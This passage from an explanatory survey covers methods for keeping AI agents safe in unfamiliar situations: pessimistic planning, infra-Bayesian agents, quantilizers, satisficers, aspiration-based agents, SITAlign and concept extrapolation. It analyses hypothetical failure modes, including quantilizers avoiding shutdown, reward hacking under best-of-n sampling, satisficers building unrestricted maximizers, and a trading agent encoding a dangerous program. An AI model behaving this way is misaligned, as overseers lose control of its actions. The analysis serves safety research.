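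A hypothetical example shows why the robot must also plan cautiously. Each step on dirt has a reward of −1, and the robot thinks a step on lava is equally likely to have a reward of −20, 0 or +20. A direct route takes three steps on dirt and two on lava, while a detour takes nine steps on dirt. The average reward for lava is 0, so the direct route has an expected reward of −3, compared with −9 for the detour. But the direct route's total could be as low as −43, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

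Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often the robot entered lava under four conditions:

- **New terrain.** The robot had an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, but the training map contained no lava.
- **Conflicting sensors.** Two sets of sensors always agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like grass to one set and like the target to the other.
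- **Raw observations.** The robot saw 50 numbers for each cell and no terrain labels. The designer fitted a reward function to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
- **Classifier.** The designer instead trained a classifier to recognize those three types of terrain, and assigned a reward to each.

A robot that took its reward function literally tended to drive into lava. In the first three conditions, the cautious robot mostly avoided lava, although nobody had penalized it. When its sensors conflicted, it went to the target that both sets of sensors recognized. Both robots did worse with the classifier, which could mislabel a lava cell as a target before the robot began to plan.

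The test maps usually offered a path much like those in training. A doctor with a brain-dead patient in 1960 had no such familiar option, because continuing and stopping treatment were both new.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also faced the problem of arbitrary zeros discussed in the previous section. They had to choose a reference outcome to which every candidate reward function would assign zero. If the reference is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Using average behaviour in training as the reference gave the best results, probably because the training and test maps were so similar.

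They expected that asking the designer further questions would be key to making good use of the robot's uncertainty. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with cautious planning. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues instead represent uncertainty about rewards with an ensemble of neural networks. Their agent samples $N$ reward functions and optimizes its average result on the $k$ under which it does worst. Setting $k = 1$ gives worst-case planning over the sample, and $k = N$ gives ordinary averaging. In a later version of the paper, this method produced cautious behaviour in every task, including a simulated drive that required planning several steps ahead.

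### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Both approaches need the truth, or something close to it, among their hypotheses. An agent that is part of the world cannot hold an exact model of it, especially if other agents are predicting what it will do. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, therefore allows a hypothesis to describe the world only in part. For each action, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and any of them may apply, as if an adversary were choosing. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that can predict objects with fixed probabilities but can only narrow down what people might do. The agent judges policies by their lowest expected reward, as in maxmin, but unlike in maxmin, it keeps counting the value of outcomes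 that the evidence has ruled out, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains. In the urn example, an agent that learns the ball is not yellow still counts the win it would have had on yellow, so it bets on black as it had planned.

An agent's regret is how far its reward falls short of the best it could guarantee if it knew which hypothesis was true. Appel and Kosoy bound this regret for *bandits*, which are repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs, and for reinforcement learning in episodes. Over $T$ rounds or episodes, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, but their algorithms may need too much computation. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a fast algorithm for a special case in which each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints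 on the average outcome. Their first version had regret of about $T^{2/3}$, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved this to about $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that reduces average regret per round from 0.01 to 0.001. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, which means a fast algorithm almost certainly does not exist. One such change is to let the possible outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball. Infra-Bayesian theory also has no good account of traps, as *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* acknowledges.

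### Whether caution makes an agent useless

An agent that assumes the worst may never do anything useful, or may do only what its mentor would do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, because both would be unfamiliar.

Aryal and colleagues used the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent to measure how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. In each run, the agent chose repeatedly between two arms. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better arm could also give a penalty of 1,000. The reported results imply 100 pulls per run and a 1% chance of this penalty on each pull of that arm. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability that was either right or badly wrong.

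| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Where most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent did get stuck pulling the worse arm nearly always. Its median regret was 39.6, and always pulling the worse arm in a safe world gives 40. Always pulling the better arm in a risky world gives a regret of 960, so always pulling the worse arm gives lower regret on average if more than 4% of worlds are risky. Designers who know the true share of risky worlds can use a Bayesian agent, which did just as well when most worlds were risky and far better when most were safe. The infra-Bayesian agent is useful when they don't know that share and a mistake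 would be very harmful.

More pulls would not have helped the frozen agent, because the safe and risky worlds differ only in what happens when it pulls the better arm. An agent that avoids that arm never learns that the arm is safe.

Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm avoids this problem because it is pessimistic only within a hypothesis. It plans for the worst the adversary could do, but assumes that the adversary can do little more than it has already done. If an option turns out worse than expected, the algorithm widens its estimate of what the adversary can do. Its optimism about the adversary's limits makes the agent try unfamiliar options, which is how it achieves low regret, but would also lead the agent into any trap it had not yet seen.

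Cohen and Hutter's agent can learn about unfamiliar options from its mentor instead of trying them itself. If the mentor tries something and no disaster follows, the world-models that predicted one lose weight. The agent can then become confident about anything the mentor does regularly.

A very pessimistic agent can still improve on its mentor by choosing better among the mentor's options, but it will rarely add a new one. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however high $\beta$ is. But as $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take falls to zero, provided that a program within the set limits can recognize such actions.

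It is uncertain how far such an agent could surpass a human mentor. Cohen and Hutter suggest asking how often people fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have seen. They tentatively answer "very often", and a 99% pessimistic agent should be able to exploit those patterns. But 99% may be far too low for safety, given the bound on unprecedented events. In the forum post, Cohen doubts that the agent would be very useful if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah adds in a comment on the post that the agent might always defer to the mentor. The theorem on queries rules this out in the long run for any fixed $\beta$ below 1, but it sets no time limit, and a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act.

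## Mild optimization: quantilizers, satisficing and target values

*Mild optimization* means pursuing an objective without seeking its maximum. The agent keeps the proxy objective its designers gave it but limits how hard it pursues it, because the proxy is probably wrong somewhere. Unlike a pessimistic agent, it doesn't need a set of hypotheses broad enough to include whatever could go wrong. The best-known design is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, introduced in 2015.

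### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer chooses actions using a proxy, a base distribution over actions and a fraction $q$. The base distribution might describe how likely a person would be to take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the proxy and takes them from the top until their total probability under the base distribution reaches $q$. It then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If the base distribution describes people, a quantilizer with $q = 1$ imitates them, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to things that people sometimes do.

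MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system designed to cure cancer. Making another fatal illness more common would reduce cancer rates, so a badly written objective might give that plan a high score. But people would almost never choose that plan, so a quantilizer would rarely choose it either.

The guarantee behind this takes two lines to prove. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of $q$, so choosing only among them multiplies each one's probability by $1/q$. An action on the boundary may get a smaller increase, and all the others drop to zero. For every action, therefore:

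$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the action's hidden cost, a number that is never negative and measures how far the proxy overstates the action's true value. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

The designers only need some reason to believe that people's actions do little harm on average, and do not have to know which actions are harmful.

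Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, with proxy scores spread evenly from near 0 to 100. The plan with the highest proxy score has a hidden harm of 1,000, and the others have none.

| Policy | Average proxy score | Average hidden cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate ($q = 1$) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| Quantilize, $q = 0.1$ | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| Quantilize, $q = 0.01$ | 100 | 100 | 0 |
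| Maximize | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The best $q$ here is about 0.14, but finding it requires estimating the average hidden cost people incur. If the estimate were 0.01 instead of 1, the best $q$ would be about 0.014. If it were 50 or more, the agent should just imitate people.

Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected proxy score. If a policy made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as the base distribution does, an adversary could put all the hidden cost on that action, and the policy would exceed the limit. Any policy that stays within the limit must therefore keep every action's probability at or below $1/q$ times its base probability, and the quantilizer raises the highest-scoring actions to that cap. A quantilizer also plans for the worst case, in the sense that it does well against an adversary who can put the hidden cost anywhere,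 as long as the average cost under the base distribution stays small.

This explains why a quantilizer doesn't drop the top of the ranking, although doing so would have removed the entire cost in the example. If the cost had been on the second-best plan, dropping the best plan would have left the average cost at 10 and lowered the score. Dropping the top helps only if the designers have reason to think the proxy's errors grow especially fast there.

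A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw $n$ actions from the base distribution and take the one with the highest proxy score, which developers of language models call best-of-$n$ sampling. An action can only be chosen if it is drawn, so its probability is at most $n$ times its base probability. In the example, the best of ten draws has an average hidden cost of just under 10 and an average score of 91, compared with 95 for the quantilizer with $q = 0.1$. Larger values of $n$ favor high proxy scores more strongly, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the true reward eventually falls as $n$ grows. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* explains that penalties for drifting from a base model belong to the same mathematical family, but the usual kind penalizes an average change in probabilities and sets no fixed cap on the probability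 of any one action.

### When quantilizing gives the best guarantee

The proof assumes that hidden costs are never negative. If some actions also have hidden benefits, the quantilizer may stop taking those actions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out how this affects the guarantee. He writes an action's true value as the proxy score $U$ plus an unstated part $I$ that may be positive or negative, and assumes that $I$ averages at least $-k$ when people act. A policy's guarantee is its lowest expected true value across all $I$ that satisfy the assumptions.

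The best policy depends on what else the designers know about $I$. With the same 1,000 plans and $k = 1$, the guarantees are as follows.

| Limit on the unstated part | Imitation | Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | 49 | 85 | −900 |
| Never below −30 | 49 | 65 | 70 |
| Never below −80 | 49 | 15 | 20 |
| No limit | 49 | none | none |

If the unstated part has a ceiling, quantilizing with a suitable $q$ gives the best guarantee. For a ceiling of $c$, the guarantee is

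$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

Even a low ceiling above zero weakens the guarantee considerably. With $c = 5$, the guarantee for $q = 0.1$ falls from 85 to 40, because small hidden benefits in most of what people do could offset a larger hidden loss in the plans the quantilizer selects from. The best $q$ rises to about 0.35, with a guarantee of about 70.

Carey proves that if the only constraint on the unstated part of the goal is a lower bound, no policy can do better than both imitation and full maximization. The worst possible loss is then the same for every action, so an agent that departs from imitation at all may as well take the action with the highest score.

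If hidden losses and hidden benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only imitation has a guarantee. Suppose one of the top 100 plans that a quantilizer picks from has a hidden loss of a million, and a plan it never picks has a hidden benefit of a million. The two cancel out when people act, but the quantilizer loses 10,000 on average. Raising both figures equally increases that loss without limit.

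Tasks with wide consequences may well be like this. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, which could happen if small choices often have large, distant effects. A ceiling is more plausible for a narrow task, where people seldom do much good that the proxy doesn't measure.

Carey also shows that other ways of combining imitation with optimization can be much worse. Some algorithms add each action's proxy score to a score for how human-like it is, then take the action with the highest total. When actions vary continuously, any one action has a base probability of zero, so it could cause an unlimited hidden loss without affecting the average loss under the base distribution.

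### Three tests with mixed results

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments. Each agent had a flawed proxy and recordings of people playing, and the quantilizers learned to imitate only the recordings that scored best on the proxy.

| Environment | Proxy | True reward | What the proxy optimizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
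| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Length of the run plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell | Much better at $q = 0.01$, similar at larger $q$ |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the proxy optimizer in all three environments. Carey's abstract describes quantilization as outperforming the baselines, but one of those baselines, imitation, did better than the quantilizers in two of the environments.

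One of those wins came in Video Pinball, the only environment where the theory gave quantilizing a guarantee, because trapping the ball can only reduce the true reward. Carey points out that, unlike the theoretical quantilizer, the practical ones had a sample of human games instead of the full base distribution, and their neural networks only approximated the behaviour they imitated. There were only 380 recorded games of pinball, so a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ had about four to learn from, and lowering $q$ produced no clear increase even in the game score. In Hopper, people who leaned further forward also tended to do better, so selecting by the proxy picked out better runs. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to train a quantilizer on few examples than of whether the theorem is useful.

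### Finding a safe base distribution in a new situation

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If people's usual actions have a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has at most a one in 10,000 chance. But if their actions in an unfamiliar situation have a 1% chance of causing one, the limit for the same quantilizer is 100%, so the guarantee gives no protection. The safety of people's habits in familiar situations is weak evidence that those habits will be safe in a new one.

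A designer could ask a language model for a distribution over what people would do in any situation someone can describe. But in an unfamiliar situation the model's prediction is an extrapolation, and even an accurate prediction is little evidence of whether people would be right.

A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution, which treats all outcomes as equally likely, is no safer. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes such quantilizers in its analysis. If most outcomes are open only to an agent that stays switched on, then for most goals those outcomes will make up most of the top tenth, and a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth will tend to avoid being switched off.

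Choosing $q$ raises a similar problem. If only harmful actions score well, every small $q$ is bad. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that strict selection can backfire if a proxy's errors follow a power law, which makes very large errors fairly common. Even when the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, the paper advises against selecting less than about the top half.

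A quantilizer can respond sensibly to an undefined goal if the programmer treats missing scores as ties. Every action then ranks equally, so the quantilizer samples from the whole base distribution. It does what people would do, which in a new situation may include waiting or asking for help.

For an ambiguous goal, the guarantee applies to each reading separately. A quantilizer that ranks plans by one reading does at most $1/q$ times as much harm under another reading as people do. This helps only if people's behaviour is acceptable under both. In 1960, doctors would usually have continued to treat a brain-dead patient whose heart was beating. Someone who considered the patient dead might count that as a serious harm. Under that reading, the base distribution would already include serious harm, and the quantilizer could do up to $1/q$ times as much.

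### Many small departures add up

An agent that quantilizes each step separately can move far from the base distribution over many steps. After $T$ steps, a particular sequence of actions can be up to $q^{-T}$ times as likely as under the base distribution. With $q = 0.1$ and ten steps, that is a factor of 10 billion.

Taylor illustrates the danger with a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution is a coin toss, so with $q = 0.5$ the trader can choose freely each time. Suppose another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the file as a program. The trader could write any program of that length, including a dangerous AI, without making any single trade more than twice as likely as the coin toss would.

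The agent could avoid this by quantilizing once, over whole sequences. The limit of $1/q$ then covers the entire run, but the agent achieves less. Taylor compares the two methods on a pair of games. In each game, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution is uniform and $q$ is 1/8. An agent that quantilizes each game separately gets an average total of 1.875, and one that quantilizes the pair gets 1.67. If only pairs with two very high numbers cause hidden harm, quantilizing separately can raise the expected harm to 64 times its level under the base distribution, while quantilizing the pair can raise it to at most 8 times.

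The difference grows with the number of steps. Over 100 such games with $q = 0.1$, quantilizing each game separately averages 0.95 per game, while quantilizing the whole sequence averages about 0.55, only slightly more than the 0.5 from naming numbers at random.

Quantilizing each game separately is safe if the games are independent and the hidden harm of a sequence is the sum of the harms of its steps. The expected total harm is then at most $1/q$ times as high as under the base distribution, however many steps there are. The trading program breaks the second condition, because its trades are harmful together but not individually.

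Kosoy extended this idea in 2018 to agents whose actions affect what they face next. The hidden cost becomes an unknown penalty attached to each state of the world. It averages at most 1 when people act, and $\eta$ sets how much it matters. Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less, and let $Z_\sigma(s)$ be the same share for people's usual policy $\sigma$. Planning for the worst possible penalty then means choosing the policy that maximizes

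$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \eta\,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

where $R$ is the proxy reward. If people spend 1% of their time in some state and the agent spends 20% there, the ratio is 20. A penalty of 100 in that state would cost people 1 on average and the agent 20. Kosoy also gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in a reasonable amount of time, so this kind of quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

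Whether this stops the trading program depends on what counts as a state. If the state includes the file written so far, any particular file of a million bits is extremely unlikely under coin tosses, so a trader that aimed for one would reach it far more often than coin tosses would, and the ratio would be enormous. If the state includes only prices and holdings, no penalty on states can account for the danger, because the states don't record the file.

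*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a simpler agent for worlds in which some states report a false reward. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then settles in one chosen at random from those whose observed reward meets a threshold. If 1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's average regret is close to zero when few states are corrupt, but the method suits only worlds where the agent can recover from any mistake, unlike the Heaven or Hell problem, where exploring would be fatal half the time.

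### A maximizer with a few bits to spend

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is really a maximizer. A maximizer allowed to send only $n$ bits can pick the best plan from a list of $2^n$ plans drawn at random from the base distribution, and that plan will usually be in about the top $1/2^n$ of the distribution. By this measure, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ performs about as well as a maximizer with seven bits, and one with $q$ at one in a million performs about as well as a maximizer with 20. The critics conclude that people who would not trust a powerful maximizer to send short messages should not trust a quantilizer.

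The comparison is a good measure of how much selection a quantilizer does. It is alarming only if a short message is enough to specify a dangerous plan, which again depends on the base distribution. If the distribution consists of random computer programs, short programs are fairly common, and one of them might start something dangerous. If the distribution describes what people do, a plan that people choose once in a trillion times takes about 40 bits to specify. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would choose it at most once in 10 billion times.

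With a very small $q$, a designer also can't build the agent by sampling, because finding a one-in-a-billion action takes about a billion draws. The agent would have to search for good actions directly, and nobody has a practical method that does this and keeps the guarantee. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

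### Satisficers and the machines they might build

Quantilizing is one way to formalize the older idea of *satisficing*. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon used this term to describe how people settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A satisficing agent accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Armstrong's example in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) is an agent that values each paperclip equally and has a threshold of nine. It meets this threshold once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximizer whose utility stopped rising at nine paperclips would keep counting them to be more certain that it had nine.

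A target of "at least nine" paperclips also allows any larger number. If the agent can build a second machine that makes as many paperclips as possible, that plan meets the target, because the expected number will far exceed nine. It may also be the easiest way to meet the target, especially if the agent would otherwise fall short. The rule gives no preference to harmless plans among those that pass, so a satisficer's behaviour depends on the order in which it considers its options.

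MIRI argues that a quantilizer is less likely than a satisficer to build a maximizer, which is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. If people would almost never hand a decision to a maximizer, the base distribution gives that action little probability, so the quantilizer will rarely take it even if it scores highest on the proxy.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the opposing point that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents. Both claims can be true, because the quantilizer's only protection against becoming or building a maximizer is that people seldom build them. That protection would be weak in an AI laboratory, where people routinely train systems to maximize a reward.

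### Aiming for a target value

In SatisfIA, a research project involving Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, agents try to make the expected total of some measure, such as the number of apples in the house, equal a set value rather than reach at least that value. The project calls this value an *aspiration*. An agent that built a machine to acquire as many apples as possible would overshoot its aspiration and therefore fail.

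The agent needs a model that predicts the results of its actions. It starts by calculating, for every state and action, the lowest and highest expected totals that are still achievable. It then repeats these steps:

1. For each action, move the current aspiration to the nearest value that is achievable after that action.
2. Pick one action whose value is at or below the aspiration, and one whose value is at or above it.
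3. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the aspiration.
4. Observe the new state and place the new aspiration at the same relative position in that state's achievable range.

Suppose the agent's aspiration is 2.5 apples and the market sells packs of three. It can stay at home and get none. It can walk to the market and buy one or two packs, for an expected 3 to 6 apples. Or it can take a bus that has a two-thirds chance of arriving in time, for an expected 2 to 4. If it randomizes between staying and walking, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack, which gives an average of 2.5 apples.

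If the two options the agent considers are staying and taking the bus, it always takes the bus, because 2.5 is within the bus's range of 2 to 4. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the new aspiration if the bus arrives in time is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75, and the agent buys a second pack with probability 1/4. It gets to the market two thirds of the time, so the average is again 2.5.

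Every step leaves the expected total unchanged, so the agent will meet any achievable aspiration in expectation if its model is correct. But an agent can hit a target on average while causing extreme outcomes. If told to restore the global temperature to its pre-industrial level, it could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming. SatisfIA's algorithm does not fix which two actions the agent considers, so designers can avoid such extremes by favouring actions that seem safer, such as those that change the environment less.

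The earlier table of readings and plans shows how much this freedom can affect the score. Suppose the agent aims for an expected score of exactly 3 under reading R1. It can choose plan C, or it can choose plan A with probability 0.3 and otherwise wait. If R2 turns out to be right, plan C still scores 3, but the gamble scores −6 on average.

Adding a second measure can rule out the gamble. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the algorithm to several measures. The aspiration becomes a set of acceptable combinations, such as ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. An agent that aimed for 3 under both R1 and R2 would have to choose plan C. The agent never combines the measures into one number, so the two readings don't need a common scale. But the designers have to think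 of both readings in advance and choose a sensible target for each.

With several measures, the achievable combinations of values form complicated shapes. To keep the calculation manageable, Dima and colleagues approximate each shape with a simplex whose corners correspond to a few reference policies. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. Their proofs assume a finite world in which the agent never returns to an earlier state and can observe everything relevant.

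A target also doesn't remove every reason to do harm. An agent that aimed for a few trillion paperclips would have no reason to make more, but it might still have reason to harm people who were in the way of making them. A target also doesn't stop the agent from leaving the work to another machine, as long as that machine hits the target. The SatisfIA researchers recognize that their agents might cause others to maximize something and have left this problem for later.

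### Thresholds for language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models. It introduces SITAlign, which maximizes one quality of a response, such as helpfulness, and only requires others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold.

A preliminary experiment tested whether reaching a threshold score would be enough. A model wrote responses to prompts from a safety dataset, and an automatic scorer rated their harmlessness from −36 to 0. OpenAI's GPT-4 then judged more than 90% of the responses scoring at least −12 to be harmless, which suggested that raising the score much further would gain little.

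SITAlign guides the model as it writes and needs no retraining. At each step, it takes the ten most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and estimates how helpful and harmless the finished response would be after each. It favours tokens that lead to more helpful responses, and gives harmlessness roughly the weight needed to keep its expected score above the threshold. A penalty keeps the model close to its usual behaviour.

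GPT-4 compared a baseline model's responses with those of SITAlign and of an earlier method that maximizes a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. On the safety dataset, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% better than the earlier method's, and SITAlign still met its target of winning or tying half the time on harmlessness. The earlier method scored higher on harmlessness. Raising SITAlign's threshold reduced helpfulness, while the gains in harmlessness soon levelled off.

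SITAlign is milder than a maximizer only in how it treats the secondary qualities. It still pushes helpfulness as high as the threshold and the penalty allow, so an error in the helpfulness score could mislead it as it would a maximizer. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves to future work whether satisficing reduces the over-optimization of faulty rewards. The threshold also comes from familiar prompts. A score of −12 meant "probably harmless" for the responses that GPT-4 checked, but the same score might not mean that for a new kind of request.

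## Extending the goal to the new situation

*Concept extrapolation* changes the goal, while abstaining, deferring, planning for the worst case and optimizing less all leave it as it was and limit what the agent does with it. The agent extends the goal's concepts to the new case while keeping as much of their meaning as possible. This is usually called *value extrapolation* when the concept is a value, a preference or a reward function. Its main advocates are Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman of the company Aligned AI, who consider it necessary for AI that acts on human values.

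### The case against holding back

The argument for extending a goal to new situations is that concepts break down so often that an agent that stopped each time would get very little done. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, hold that every concept outside mathematics is a label for features that usually occur together, and that these features stop occurring together when the world changes enough. They imagine a police AI that has learned that death means a stopped heart, and so arrests heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. They call such breakdowns "ubiquitous". Parliaments spend much of their time clarifying concepts for new situations, dictionaries keep revising their definitions, and machine learning models get worse after deployment.

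Caution also relies on concepts that can break down. Armstrong's slides *“Generalised” models* point out that a conservative agent has to know when to be conservative, and that "low impact" means keeping the world's features similar to what they were before. Someone has to choose those features. One proposed measure of impact charges an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a range of other goals $R'$:

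$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{R'}\left|Q_{R'}(s,a)-Q_{R'}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

$Q_{R'}(s,a)$ is how well the agent could achieve $R'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. An agent that seized a factory could achieve many goals better than before, so its penalty would be large. But Armstrong constructed a case in which the agent builds a second machine. The formula counts only what the agent itself could achieve, so the second machine can gain power without raising the penalty, making the penalty a decoupled proxy for caution.

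The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks. Most breakdowns are trivial, like a car in a new colour, and an agent needs to stop only when a breakdown affects its choice. Goel and colleagues' pendulum agent, for instance, rarely stopped in familiar conditions. It would also have been better for the police AI to stop and ask before arresting any surgeons.

The second half is harder to answer, though it affects some methods more than others. Plaut and colleagues' agent and the quantilizer need no concept of impact, but each depends on a judgment that can fail in a new situation. The agent depends on a judgment about which states are similar, and the quantilizer on one about what people would do.

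### Generating readings and mixing them

In Armstrong and Gorman's method, the agent first generates several readings of its goal that fit the known cases, then chooses among them. Suppose designers train a very capable agent on videos of happy people. One reading is that its goal is to make people happy, and another is that its goal is to make videos of happy people. These readings conflict when the agent could produce such videos without making anyone happy, so it can ask its designers about such a case.

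If nobody answers, the agent can maximize a conservative mix of the readings, such as $\log R_1 + \log R_2$. Suppose it has 100 units of resources, and each unit can either make one person happy or produce 1,000 videos.

| Units spent on people | Happy people (R1) | Videos (R2) | R1 + R2 | log R1 + log R2 (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99,000 | 99,001 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 50,000 | 50,050 | 6.4 |
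| 99 | 99 | 1,000 | 1,099 | 5.0 |

An agent that maximized the plain sum would make only videos. With the logarithms, the agent splits its resources evenly, because no number of extra videos can make up for losing the last happy person. The result is a great many pointless videos and 50 happy people.

The mix avoids part of the scale problem that affects averages and maxmin. If each unit made a million videos, every figure in the last column would rise by 3, and the agent would still choose an even split. But the scores under each reading need a meaningful zero. If R2 also counted 50,000 videos that already existed, the agent would spend 75 units on people instead of 50. The mix is also undefined for negative scores, such as the −20s in the earlier table of readings and plans.

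Every reading in the mix gets a share of the resources, including the foolish ones. If ten readings each need separate resources, the right one gets 10 units out of 100. Weighting each reading's logarithm by its probability helps if the agent has good probabilities. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, people would get 80 units.

The mix works best when one plan can serve both readings with little extra effort. In the video game CoinRun, agents trained on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end tend to ignore a coin placed elsewhere and run to the right. An agent with a mixed goal could pick up the coin on its way to the right-hand end. No such compromise is possible for a brain-dead patient on a ventilator. If continuing treatment scores zero under one reading and stopping scores zero under the other, the mix is minus infinity for both and gives the doctor no reason to prefer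 either.

### Training a network to find different readings

The method depends on the agent finding the right interpretation of the goal, and ordinary training makes this unlikely. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show a chest drain, which doctors use to treat the condition. A standard classifier can learn to look for the drain, and will then do badly on patients who have not yet been treated. Training several networks separately does not help much, because each tends to learn the same easy feature.

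Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trained one network with several output "heads", each of which gives its own answer. Every head has to label the training examples correctly. The heads also label a set of unlabelled examples from the new situation, and training pushes their answers there towards statistical independence by reducing the *mutual information* between each pair:

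$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of new examples on which the first head answers $a$ and the second answers $b$.

Suppose the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, while the new pictures show all four combinations equally often. A head that recognizes animals and a head that recognizes backgrounds will agree on half of the new pictures. Knowing one head's prediction doesn't help predict the other's, so the mutual information is zero. Rewarding plain disagreement would not work as well. A head that reversed the first head's prediction on every new picture would disagree with it completely while using the same features. The mutual information would then be 1 bit, the highest possible for two labels.

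To choose a head, the system asks a person to label the new examples on which the heads disagree most. A single picture of a cow in the desert can settle whether the label refers to the animal or the background. In tests where a misleading feature matched the label perfectly throughout training, this method did better with 4 labels from the new situation than two standard retraining methods did with 128.

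These were classification tasks, usually with two heads, but a real goal may have far more than two readings. The method also needs examples on which the readings conflict. *Diversify and Disambiguate* takes them from unlabelled data, but *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) points out that such data may be as skewed as the training set. If a model learns to tell men from women using photographs in which all the women are blond and none of the men are, more photographs of the same kind cannot show that it is relying on hair colour. An agent facing the first case of a new kind has the same problem, because it has no similar cases to compare.

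Language models learn misleading cues as well. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on restaurant reviews selected so that the positive ones mentioned ambiance and the negative ones did not. The model learned to label reviews as positive whenever they mentioned ambiance. The researchers could test for this because they had set aside 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern.

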